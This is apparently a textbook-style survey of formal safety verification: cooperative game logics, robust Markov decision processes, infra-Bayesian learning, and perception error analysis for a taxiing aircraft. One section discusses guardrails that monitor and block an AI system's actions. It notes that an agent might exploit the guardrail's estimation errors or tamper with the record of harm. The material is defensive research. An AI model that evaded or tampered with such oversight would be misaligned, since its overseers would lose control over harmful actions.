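Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, bring separate goals into the logic of hybrid games. They regard proofs in the zero-sum version, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, as safe but unnecessarily conservative. In their logic, ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel has a strategy for reaching her goal P in the game α, knowing that Demon's goal is Q. The formula [α](P, Q) means that Demon can reach Q, knowing that Angel's goal is P. The moves are the same as before, but the players now behave "semi-competitively":

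- A player who can win never chooses a losing option.
- If several options win, the player chooses one that lets the other player win too, where there is one.
- A player who can't win does not help the other.

Both players can therefore win or lose together. Their winning regions overlap, and some states belong to neither.

The paper's main example concerns two planes on the ground. Angel's plane needs 3 litres of orange juice and Demon's needs 5 litres of tomato juice, and each player has plenty of what the other lacks. Angel first fills Demon's tank for as long as she likes, and then Demon fills hers:

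    o = 0 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨{t′ = 1}; {o′ = 1}ᵈ⟩(o = 3, t = 5)

If t = 5 when Demon's turn comes, he has already won. The amount of orange juice makes no difference to him, so the tie-break applies and he stops at 3 litres. If t has any other value, he has lost, and Angel can't count on his help. She therefore pours exactly 5 litres, and both win. In the zero-sum logic she could not win, because Demon would stop at an amount other than 3 litres.

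Butte and Platzer prove that Angel can win a game in exactly two cases. In the first, she can force P against an adversary. In the second, the two players can reach a state where P and Q both hold if they act as a single team that makes every choice, including Demon's. The second case treats Demon's choices as helpful and includes a reason to expect that help. In the climb-or-descend example, the protected aircraft can guarantee safety even if it chooses first, provided that both pilots have the goal a ≠ b.

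### Why the tie-break is necessary

A logic of games should be monotone, which means that making the goals easier never makes a player lose. Suppose Demon sets x to 0 or 1 and Angel wants x = 1. If Demon also wants x = 1, he picks 1 and Angel wins. Now suppose Demon's goal becomes easier, so that any value satisfies him. Without the tie-break, he might pick 0, and the easier goal would make Angel lose. With the tie-break, he still picks 1.

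The proofs depend on monotonicity. A prover who has established a strict goal expects the weaker one to follow, and Butte and Platzer need the property to define who wins a game with repetition. But the tie-break is a substantial assumption about behaviour, because a driver who is indifferent between two lanes may not notice that one would help somebody else.

### When each player relies on the other

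Butte and Platzer warn that two players with a shared goal can still cause a disaster if each relies on the other to prevent it. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on and are safe if at least one turns. The designer of aircraft A uses a model in which A chooses first. In this model, A can fly straight on because B will see this and must turn to meet its own goal. The designer of B makes the same argument with B choosing first. Both formulas are true, but both aircraft fly straight on and collide.

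Within a single model, the logic prevents this. The players move in a fixed order and see every earlier move, so one of them makes the last choice that can avert the collision. That player is not allowed to choose a losing option and rely on the other to avert the collision. A joint win also requires a single run on which both goals hold, and there is no such run if each player only relies on the other.

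However, neither proof ensures that the two designers assumed the same order, and a winning region does not determine which of several winning options a player will take. The aircraft therefore need a common rule, such as "both turn right", and the proof should cover two controllers that follow it.

With more than two parties, the designer has to say who cooperates with whom. In *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, Butte (2026) writes this into the formula by naming coalitions. The members of a coalition pursue all of their goals together, and everyone outside it may be adversarial. In one example, a car driver and a motorcyclist reach a filling station that has 5 litres of petrol left, and each needs all of it. The attendant doesn't mind who gets it. A tie-break in favour of "the other player" can't decide who does, because the attendant faces two other players with incompatible goals.

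Some coalitions containing the driver can win, since the driver and the attendant can win together. Not all of them can, because the driver alone depends on the attendant's choice, and all three together would need 10 litres. Butte proves that a claim about any one coalition reduces to a two-player game between its members and everyone else. A safety proof in this form therefore shows whose cooperation it requires. If the coalition contains only the protected system, the result is the ordinary adversarial proof.

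### When a shared goal is a safe assumption

People's goals are often narrower than a designer assumes. Both pilots want to avoid a collision, but air traffic control may also have told the intruder's pilot to descend. That pilot's full goal is then a ≠ b *and* b = descend. If the protected aircraft chooses first and descends, the other pilot can no longer meet that goal, and the semi-competitive logic does not imply that the pilot will climb instead. Monotonicity does not help, because it covers goals that are easier than assumed, and this one is harder. A designer can establish goals most easily for a machine with a published specification, but mostly has to guess those of a stranger in the street.

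The other party also has to be competent. A rational opponent in these games never picks a dominated strategy, but a real pilot has only a few seconds to find a good strategy. Butte and Platzer leave to future work the case of players who fail to cooperate when they should, and suggest that such players would have to explicitly agree to cooperate. A monitor can provide some protection. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that computes how an environment could defeat the controller, then checks during operation whether the real environment is behaving that way. If it is, the controller calls a human operator before the situation becomes critical. The check works equally well whether the environment is malicious or incompetent, provided the operator has time to act.

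Good intentions and skill are not enough to prevent accidents if the parties see different situations or get conflicting instructions, as happened before the Überlingen mid-air collision. In the game logics, players always know the full state, each other's goals and whose turn it is. A driver who can't see past a lorry knows much less, so the evidence for a shared goal has to cover what each party can observe and when.

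An adversarial proof holds whatever the other party wants, so a designer should attempt it first and assume a shared goal only where that proof fails, preferably where a mistake about the goal does little harm. If a robot wrongly expects a human to leave the charging lane, its battery goes flat. But an aircraft may hit an intruder that it wrongly expects to turn, so its proof should not rely on the turn as long as the aircraft can get clear by itself.

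## Probabilities and sets of probabilities

If a car's radar can miss a pedestrian on any scan, an adversarial model lets it miss on every scan, and no braking rule is safe in that model. A helpful or nominal model assumes that the radar never misses. Neither model fits a radar that is known to miss on about one scan in twenty. We can instead treat misses as random and prove that a collision is unlikely enough, rather than impossible.

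### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

In a Markov chain, every step is random. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The model therefore determines the probability of any event, such as "the radar misses twice in a row".

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state a player picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. Suppose the radar looks twice. Before each look the pedestrian stands either in the open, where the radar misses with probability 0.2, or behind a parked van, where it misses with probability 0.8. The probability that both looks miss depends on the pedestrian's strategy. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which that probability has a single value. Over all strategies, the maximum is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the minimum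 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

A safety claim has to use the maximum probability of harm if the environment makes the choices, but can use the minimum if the designer makes them. These are the adversarial and helpful readings again, with a probability in place of "true" or "false". If the environment and the designer both make choices, the model is a stochastic game, and the designer looks for the strategy that minimizes the maximum probability of harm.

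The calculation runs backwards, like the one for weakest preconditions. At a choice it takes the largest or smallest of the later values, and at a chance step it takes their probability-weighted average. In a model with loops, a tool repeats the calculation until the values settle, which is called value iteration.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers usually estimate probabilities from data and so know them only roughly. An interval Markov decision process sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. An imaginary opponent, called nature, picks any probabilities that lie within these limits and add up to 1. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) fits such a model to a vision system.

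Suppose one step of a drive leads to a collision with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, to a skid with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and to clear road with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A skid later ends in a collision one time in ten, and clear road never does. Suilen and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding nature's worst choice of probabilities. It starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.71, and assigns the remaining 0.29 to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. The probability of an immediate collision rises to 0.05, that of a skid to 0.3, and that of clear road by the last 0.05, to 0.65. The total probability of a collision is then 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08. Assigning the 0.29 to the best outcomes first gives the minimum, 0.02.

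A robust Markov decision process is the general version. Nature picks the transition probabilities from a set that can take any form. The set may link probabilities to each other, for example by requiring the radar to be equally bad in both places.

### What nature knows when it chooses

Limits on the probabilities do not fully describe the adversary. Suppose the engineer knows only that the radar misses with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 on each of two looks. If exactly one look misses, the readings conflict and the car makes an emergency stop in traffic. The probability of an emergency stop depends on when the adversary sets the miss probability.

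| When nature sets the miss probability | Minimum chance of exactly one miss | Maximum chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, for both looks | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Separately for each look, in advance | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| For the second look, after seeing the first result | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If both looks have the same miss probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of exactly one miss is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, at p = 0.5. If the two looks can have different miss probabilities, the maximum is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, reached with 0.8 for one look and 0.2 for the other. If the second probability can also depend on the first result, the maximum rises to 0.8, with 0.2 after a miss and 0.8 after a detection. An engineer who reports only "between 0.2 and 0.8" therefore leaves open whether the maximum is 0.5, 0.68 or 0.8, because the range doesn't specify which of these cases applies.

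In the first row the uncertainty is static, because nature's first choice binds the second, and in the other two it is dynamic. A related property, rectangularity, concerns ties between different states. Suppose the model has separate states for the first look, the second look after a miss, and the second look after a detection. An uncertainty set is rectangular if nature can choose in each of these states without regard to the others, which gives 0.80. To get 0.68, the modeller has to require the same probability in both second-look states, and to get 0.50, in all three. (There are two grades of rectangularity. The stricter one also lets nature choose separately for each action, while the weaker one allows ties between actions in the same state.)

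Most tools assume rectangularity because it keeps the calculation easy. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only the two rectangular kinds work with step-by-step backward calculation. For convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, Suilen and colleagues report that finding a strategy's worst-case reward takes polynomial time with rectangularity and is NP-hard without it, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also reports that restricting nature makes the answers less pessimistic but harder to compute.

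An engineer can always drop the ties and use the larger, rectangular set. This is an over-approximation, so 0.80 is a valid upper limit even if the true maximum is 0.50. The limit is exact for some events. For example, the chance that both looks miss is at most 0.64 in every row, because choosing the same high value each time maximizes it.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, Grand-Clément (2026) considers adversaries that can change the probabilities at every step, and classifies them by what they see before choosing: both the current state and the agent's action, only the state, or neither. In the middle row of the table, nature sees neither, since it sets the second probability before it learns the first result. Seeing the action can matter as much as seeing the state. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one probability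 between 0.1 and 0.9 affects the agent's two actions in opposite ways. Nature can limit the agent's expected reward to 55 if nature sees the action, but only to 75 otherwise.

The adversary's powers also determine whether learning is worthwhile. Grand-Clément shows that if nature sees the current state before it sets each step's probabilities, the agent has an optimal strategy that ignores the past. Remembering the past can help if nature must choose the probabilities once and for all, as with the car that always pulls to the same side when braking.

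### What independence hides

Suppose each look misses with probability at most 0.05. If the looks are independent, both miss with probability at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Without independence, the probability that both miss is only guaranteed to be at most 0.05, because two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone. It can reach 0.05 if the second look misses exactly when the first does, as it would if mud on the sensor caused every miss. A third look lowers the independent bound to 0.000125 but leaves the other at 0.05.

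Making nature more powerful does not solve this problem. In an interval model, the limit of 0.05 applies to the second look whatever happened on the first, so even an adversary that sees the first result can't push the probability of two misses above 0.0025. A test drive in which the radar missed 5% of all looks doesn't support that limit, because it measures the average miss rate, not the rate just after a miss. If the radar misses 60% of the time just after a miss, both looks miss with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, twelve times the probability for independent looks. The engineer has to measure the miss rate just after a miss, or add a "muddy" state to the model with its own miss probability.

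### Choosing between actions

An engineer who wants to prove a limit on harm needs to check only the worst member of the set. Choosing between actions requires a decision rule, and the usual rules disagree. Suppose a delivery robot is in fog, where its radar may not work. The table gives an invented score for each option and its regret, which is how far that score falls below the best option's score in the same circumstances.

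| Option | Radar works | Radar fails | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Slow down | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| Wait | 40 | 40 | 60 |

**Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case, so the robot waits. The main objection is that the rule ignores how plausible the worst case is. A one-in-a-billion hypothesis in the set counts as much as a likely one, so the choice can depend entirely on which hypotheses the modeller includes. Defenders can cite Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived the rule in 1989 from axioms about rational preferences.

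**Hurwicz's weighting**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best cases. With equal weights the scores are 50, 47.5 and 40, so the robot drives on. No evidence determines the weight, and a good enough best case can outweigh a disastrous worst case.

**Minimax regret** picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, so the robot slows down. The objection is that the choice can depend on options that nobody would take. If waiting becomes impossible, the best score with a failed radar drops from 40 to 30. The greatest regret of driving on then drops to 30, while that of slowing down stays at 35, so the robot drives on.

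With **a single prior**, the engineer gives each hypothesis a probability and picks the option with the best average result. The robot waits if the probability that the radar works is below 0.29, slows down if it is between 0.29 and 0.46, and drives on if it is higher. But the engineer may have no grounds for choosing between 0.2 and 0.5. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against always settling on one precise probability. The main alternative is to represent a belief by a set of probabilities. This approach has a long history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reviews it.

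Maximin is the natural rule for a safety proof, because a limit that holds for every member of the set also holds for the true probabilities, as long as they are in the set. The other rules don't guarantee this. Two lines of work in AI safety combine this idea with learning.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world, and its strongest guarantees assume that one of them is true. An agent inside the world can't hold a complete description of it, especially if the world contains other agents as complex as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the world only partially. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a version in which a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes for each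 action. Nature can pick a different distribution from the set every time, in response to everything the agent has done. For a household robot, for example, fixed probabilities may describe how objects move, but describing how people behave requires a set of distributions.

The agent is not told which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy compare it with one that is, and that plans against the worst distribution in the set. If V is the average reward that such an agent could guarantee, then

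regret after T rounds = T × V − the expected total reward

For a class of repeated decisions called robust linear bandits, they give a method whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, whatever nature does within the true hypothesis. Ignoring constants, regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and this average keeps shrinking as T grows. If several hypotheses are true of the same environment, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

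That method takes too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for a special case, also with regret of about √T. The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it has reason to expect. It picks the action with the best worst case, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the region, and repeats that action until the average outcome strays too far. Then it enlarges the region and picks again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T, working from their notes.

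The special case is narrow because it requires the possible actions and outcomes to form balls, and the rewards and constraints to be linear. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the problem becomes NP-hard. In another variant, learning is hard even though finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems, and describe it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability may change at every step. The agent always takes the second option because it guarantees at least a 0.4 chance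 of reward. It keeps doing so even if the first option gives better results a thousand times in a row, since an adversary could be making it look attractive. Under a uniform prior over the intervals, the second option is also the better choice, but under other priors the first is.

A second test shows the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. One option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the option that gives rewards more often also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The agent plans for whichever is worse, a safe world or a risky one, but uses ordinary Bayesian learning to find out which option gives rewards more often. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest average reward.

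| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

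The √T guarantee is seriously limited for safety because it concerns average reward over many rounds, each of which starts afresh, and allows bad rounds while the agent is learning. That is acceptable for a recommendation system, but if a car kills somebody in its first week, good performance later can't make up for it. The guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis on the list to be true, although a partial hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete one.

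### A cautious bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a separate program that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. They compare it to a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world, where one member is right but no one knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of that probability can hide a warning from the member who is right, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as that member's. The guardrail considers only theories that remain plausible given the data, so that far-fetched theories don't determine what it blocks.

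Their simplest result applies when the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability (its probability given the data) and predicted harm. After enough observations, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

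A second result does not assume independence and holds at every step. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the guardrail never drops the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm given by any remaining theory is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

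The following invented example has four theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Fraction of the running total | Predicted harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average of the harm estimates is 0.071. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B and gives an estimate of 0.05, which is less cautious than the average. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and gives 0.40. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and the designer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.005, so the guardrail also keeps D and gives 0.90. With a million theories with equal priors, α would have to be below five in a hundred million for the same confidence. An α small enough for the guarantee therefore tends to produce an estimate so high that the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

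Bengio and colleagues found the same tension in an experiment. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a set threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

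The experiment also shows why a limit on each action is not a limit on a whole run. If every action has a 0.1 chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per step. (Errors in the world model can build up over many steps too.)

The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior probability, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to weaken. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem, along with computing the posterior and quickly finding the most cautious plausible theory. Another open problem is correcting for the errors a neural network makes in those two computations, which an agent might learn to exploit. Tampering with the record of harm is a separate danger. As long as the record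 has been accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "the record shows harm" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both. If the "harm happened" theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

More recent work develops this idea into a complete design. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), Bengio's organisation LawZero has a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that monitors other models and blocks their actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block a prediction that raises the probability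 of harm from 1% to 2% (a log-odds increase of 0.70) but allow one that raises it from 50% to 60% (an increase of 0.41), although the second adds ten times as much probability of harm. The paper states that the threshold needs a separate analysis for situations where withholding is itself risky.

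## Sensors and learned perception

The aircraft proofs assumed exact measurements of position and velocity. A real controller acts on an estimate of the true state, which in newer systems often comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. Because every decision depends on this estimate, a bad assumption about it can undermine an otherwise correct proof.

Perception errors are harder to bound than the movements of other people, because tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake and no comparable law limits how badly a network can misread an image. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is easy to require a car to stay in its lane but hard to define a lane in terms of pixels. The errors also depend on light, weather and road surface in ways nobody has fully described.

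An adversary in the model may also know more than the controller. If it picks each error after seeing the true state, it can report that a plane is left of the centreline exactly when the plane is drifting right. A real camera's errors can't be timed this way. The controller sees only the estimate, so it needs an action safe in every state that could have produced it. The aircraft proofs had a milder version of this problem with the intruder's unseen acceleration.

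### Four readings of an estimate

| Reading | Estimate in the model | Kind of choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Always the true state | Nominal | Ignores every error |
| Arbitrarily wrong | Anything, at every step | Adversarial, without limits | Often makes safety impossible to prove |
| Wrong within a contract | Anything within stated limits around the truth | Adversarial, with limits | Somebody has to show that the network stays within the limits |
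| Wrong with measured probabilities | Random, with frequencies from test data | Chance | The frequencies may change |

Under the second reading, the adversary can trigger any of the controller's commands by supplying the estimate that leads to it. A safety proof then exists only if no sequence of those commands can cause harm.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) compares the first two readings on an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. The controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

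The simplest model divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. With perfect perception, a model checker found no way for the plane to reach an error. With arbitrary estimates, two mistakes are enough:

1. The plane is in the middle strip and heading straight, but the network reports that it is heading left. The controller turns right, which takes the plane into the right-hand strip with its nose pointing right.
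2. The network reports that the plane is in the middle and heading straight. The controller goes straight on, and the plane leaves the taxiway.

(The grid exaggerates the danger somewhat, since one turn moves the plane a third of the way across.)

### The weakest assumption on the network

Neither result helps an engineer whose network is usually right. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated which mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate. They left the camera and the network out of the model and looked for the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. The calculation has five steps:

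1. Combine the models of the controller and the plane's motion, mark the error states, and hide every event except those that the assumption may mention.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the plane can reach an error from some state before the network gives another estimate, that state counts as an error too.
3. Merge the states that the visible events can't tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group is.
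4. Send any sequence of events that the system can never produce to an extra, harmless state, so that the assumption places no restriction on it.
5. Delete the errors and every transition into them. The sequences that remain are the allowed ones.

Suppose the plane is in the right-hand strip and heading right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right takes it past the angle limit, so only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left: "middle, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". The first two are wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract such rules for individual images, which lets the network's developers test it more leniently than by requiring the exact state. Their industry partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

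If the assumption can refer to both true states and estimates, a perception system keeps the plane safe exactly when it satisfies the assumption. Because a taxiing plane has no access to its true state, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version that refers only to estimates, so a monitor can check it as the plane moves. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the plane. With 101 strips instead of three, it has 301 states, the model has 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

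The assumptions are small because the plane can safely reach few combinations of strip and heading. In the three-strip model it can reach exactly seven, and the assumption has one state for each. The plane starts from a known position and its modelled motion is deterministic, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine where the plane is. The monitor in effect tracks the plane by dead reckoning. Its guarantee treats the camera as an adversary but assumes the plane moves as modelled, so a gust of wind or a skidding wheel would make the tracked position wrong.

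The monitor stops the system when an estimate breaks the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed that the monitored plane never violates either safety property, then used TaxiNet's measured error rates to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability that an estimate breaks the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version, so the monitor will almost surely stop the plane eventually.

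The listed error rates show how quickly this can happen. If the plane is in the middle and heading straight, the controller turns right unnecessarily with probability 0.29, mostly because the network often estimates that the plane is heading left. Once the plane is in the right-hand strip and heading right, the next estimate breaks the assumption with probability 0.26. Including the much smaller risk on the left, the probability that the monitor stops the plane within two steps is about 0.08. Without the monitor, the plane would leave the taxiway or turn too far, so ordinary mistakes are enough to cause the failure.

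### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, obtained such rates by running TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. The plane was heading straight in 7,035 of them. The network classified 67.5% of these correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right. These frequencies become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. The chain represents the network only through them, so the network's number of parameters no longer matters.

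The counts also show how unrealistic an unlimited adversary is. Of the 7,024 images in which the plane was to one side of the centre, TaxiNet put it on the opposite side in only eight. An unlimited adversary would make that mistake whenever doing so caused the most harm.

But a mistake that is missing from the data can still happen. TaxiNet never placed the plane on the right in the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.75%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, they ignored unobserved transitions, which amounts to treating them as impossible. The interval calculation was also too slow to get beyond four steps within two hours.

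They also explicitly assume that the images are independent samples and that the distribution they come from never changes. Changing light breaks both assumptions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and found that its heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on the bright images and 53.87% accurate on the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps for a plane with at least a 0.9 probability of starting in the centre and heading straight. It was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A model that pooled all the images gave 0.307, about ten times the figure for bright light and just over half the figure for the dark.

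An engineer may not know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers every order of conditions. The engineer looks for a condition φ on where the plane is likely to be, such as "the probability of being near the edge is at most 0.1". Suppose that for each kind of light, a block of steps that starts with φ true leads to an error with probability at most ε, and φ is true again at the end if no error has happened. Then any sequence of k blocks has an error probability of at most

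1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.02 and ten blocks, the bound is 0.18. This model treats the sequence of lighting conditions as adversarial and the errors within each condition as random, which seems sensible. It still requires a complete list of conditions, and dusk and glare from a wet surface would each need their own images.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

Measured frequencies raise two more doubts. They may be inaccurate because the sample was small, and they may no longer apply where somebody uses the system. Peper and colleagues address the first by replacing each frequency with a confidence interval, which produces an interval Markov decision process. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. The result is a nested guarantee:

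with confidence at least 1 − α, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β

The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the data. With α = 0.05, if engineers repeated the calculation many times, with fresh data each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be true.

The main example is a simulated agent in a 12-by-12 square that moves at most 0.7 units per step. It succeeds if it gets within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps without hitting the barriers at the far edges. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random noise. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles with sides of 0.5 units and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the lower bound on the probability of success was 0.69 starting from the corner (0, 0) and 0.84 starting from (7.5, 7.5).

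In four test sets of 1,000 runs each, with the noise unchanged, every run succeeded. This is consistent with a lower bound of 0.69 but shows that the bound is loose. Some of the gap comes from the width of the intervals, and the rest comes from the tiles.

### An adversary made by the grid

Peper and colleagues tried several tile sizes with α fixed at 0.05. The last column gives conformance confidence, their measure of whether the model fits new data.

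| Side of each tile | Lower bound on success | Conformance confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The agent, its sensor and the noise were the same in every row. The bound changed because the model records only which tile the agent is in, and the model checker uses the worst-case position within that tile.

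A one-dimensional version shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the agent stands at the left edge of a tile 1 unit wide and moves 0.7 to the right, which leaves it in the same tile. The model records only the tile, so in the model the agent may start its next step back at the left edge. An adversary can choose that position at every step and keep the agent in the tile until time runs out, although the real agent would have left on its second step. With tiles 0.5 wide, a step of 0.7 always reaches a new tile.

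This adversary comes from over-approximation and doesn't correspond to anything in the world. An over-approximate model allows everything the real system can do, and more. Peper and colleagues checked that their model covered all the real trajectories they had recorded, but it allowed roughly five times as many transitions as the real system made.

The bound of 0.9998 is hard to reconcile with the main result of 0.69, which also used tiles of 0.5, and Peper and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even so, the trend suggests that a low bound may result from a bad sensor or only from a coarse grid, so an engineer should refine the grid before replacing the sensor.

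Refinement takes a lot of data, however. Halving the tiles' sides in two dimensions quadruples the number of tiles, and also the amount of data if each tile needs 200 estimates. Peper and colleagues' second example is a simulated car that finds its position from noisy images and has to climb a hill. They needed 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and the bounds of 0.9991 that they report are for starting points already close to the goal, such as position 0.2 at full speed with the goal at 0.45.

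### A median is not a confidence level

Peper and colleagues address the second doubt by collecting data in the new environment. For each tile, they calculate the probability, given the new data, that the error frequencies there lie within the model's intervals. They take the median over all tiles as the conformance confidence of the whole model.

With unchanged noise, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78. Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias of 2.45 to 3.00 units to the noise. The share of successful runs fell to between 0.025 and 0.505, and the median was 0.0000 in all ten cases. The medians clearly separate the biased noise from the unchanged noise, but the changes were drastic. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which an engineer would most need help detecting, because they couldn't conclusively label them as inside or outside the model.

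Their theorem for new environments requires the frequencies in *every* tile to lie within the intervals. With a median confidence of 0.75, 287 of the 576 tiles could have a confidence of zero, including those next to the barriers. Even if every tile had a confidence of 0.75 and the tiles were independent, the probability that all of them met this requirement would be 0.75⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁷². To be 95% sure of all 576 without assuming independence, an engineer would need a confidence of about 99.99% in each one.

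Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value is often low just because the new data contain few visits to that tile. This is a good reason to use the median as an alarm that conditions have changed, but it doesn't justify using it as the outer probability in the guarantee. They suggest concentrating the validation on the states that matter most in the verification, which would make a joint confidence over the relevant tiles easier to reach.

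### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the network may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions on a set R of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every state in R and every listed environment, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

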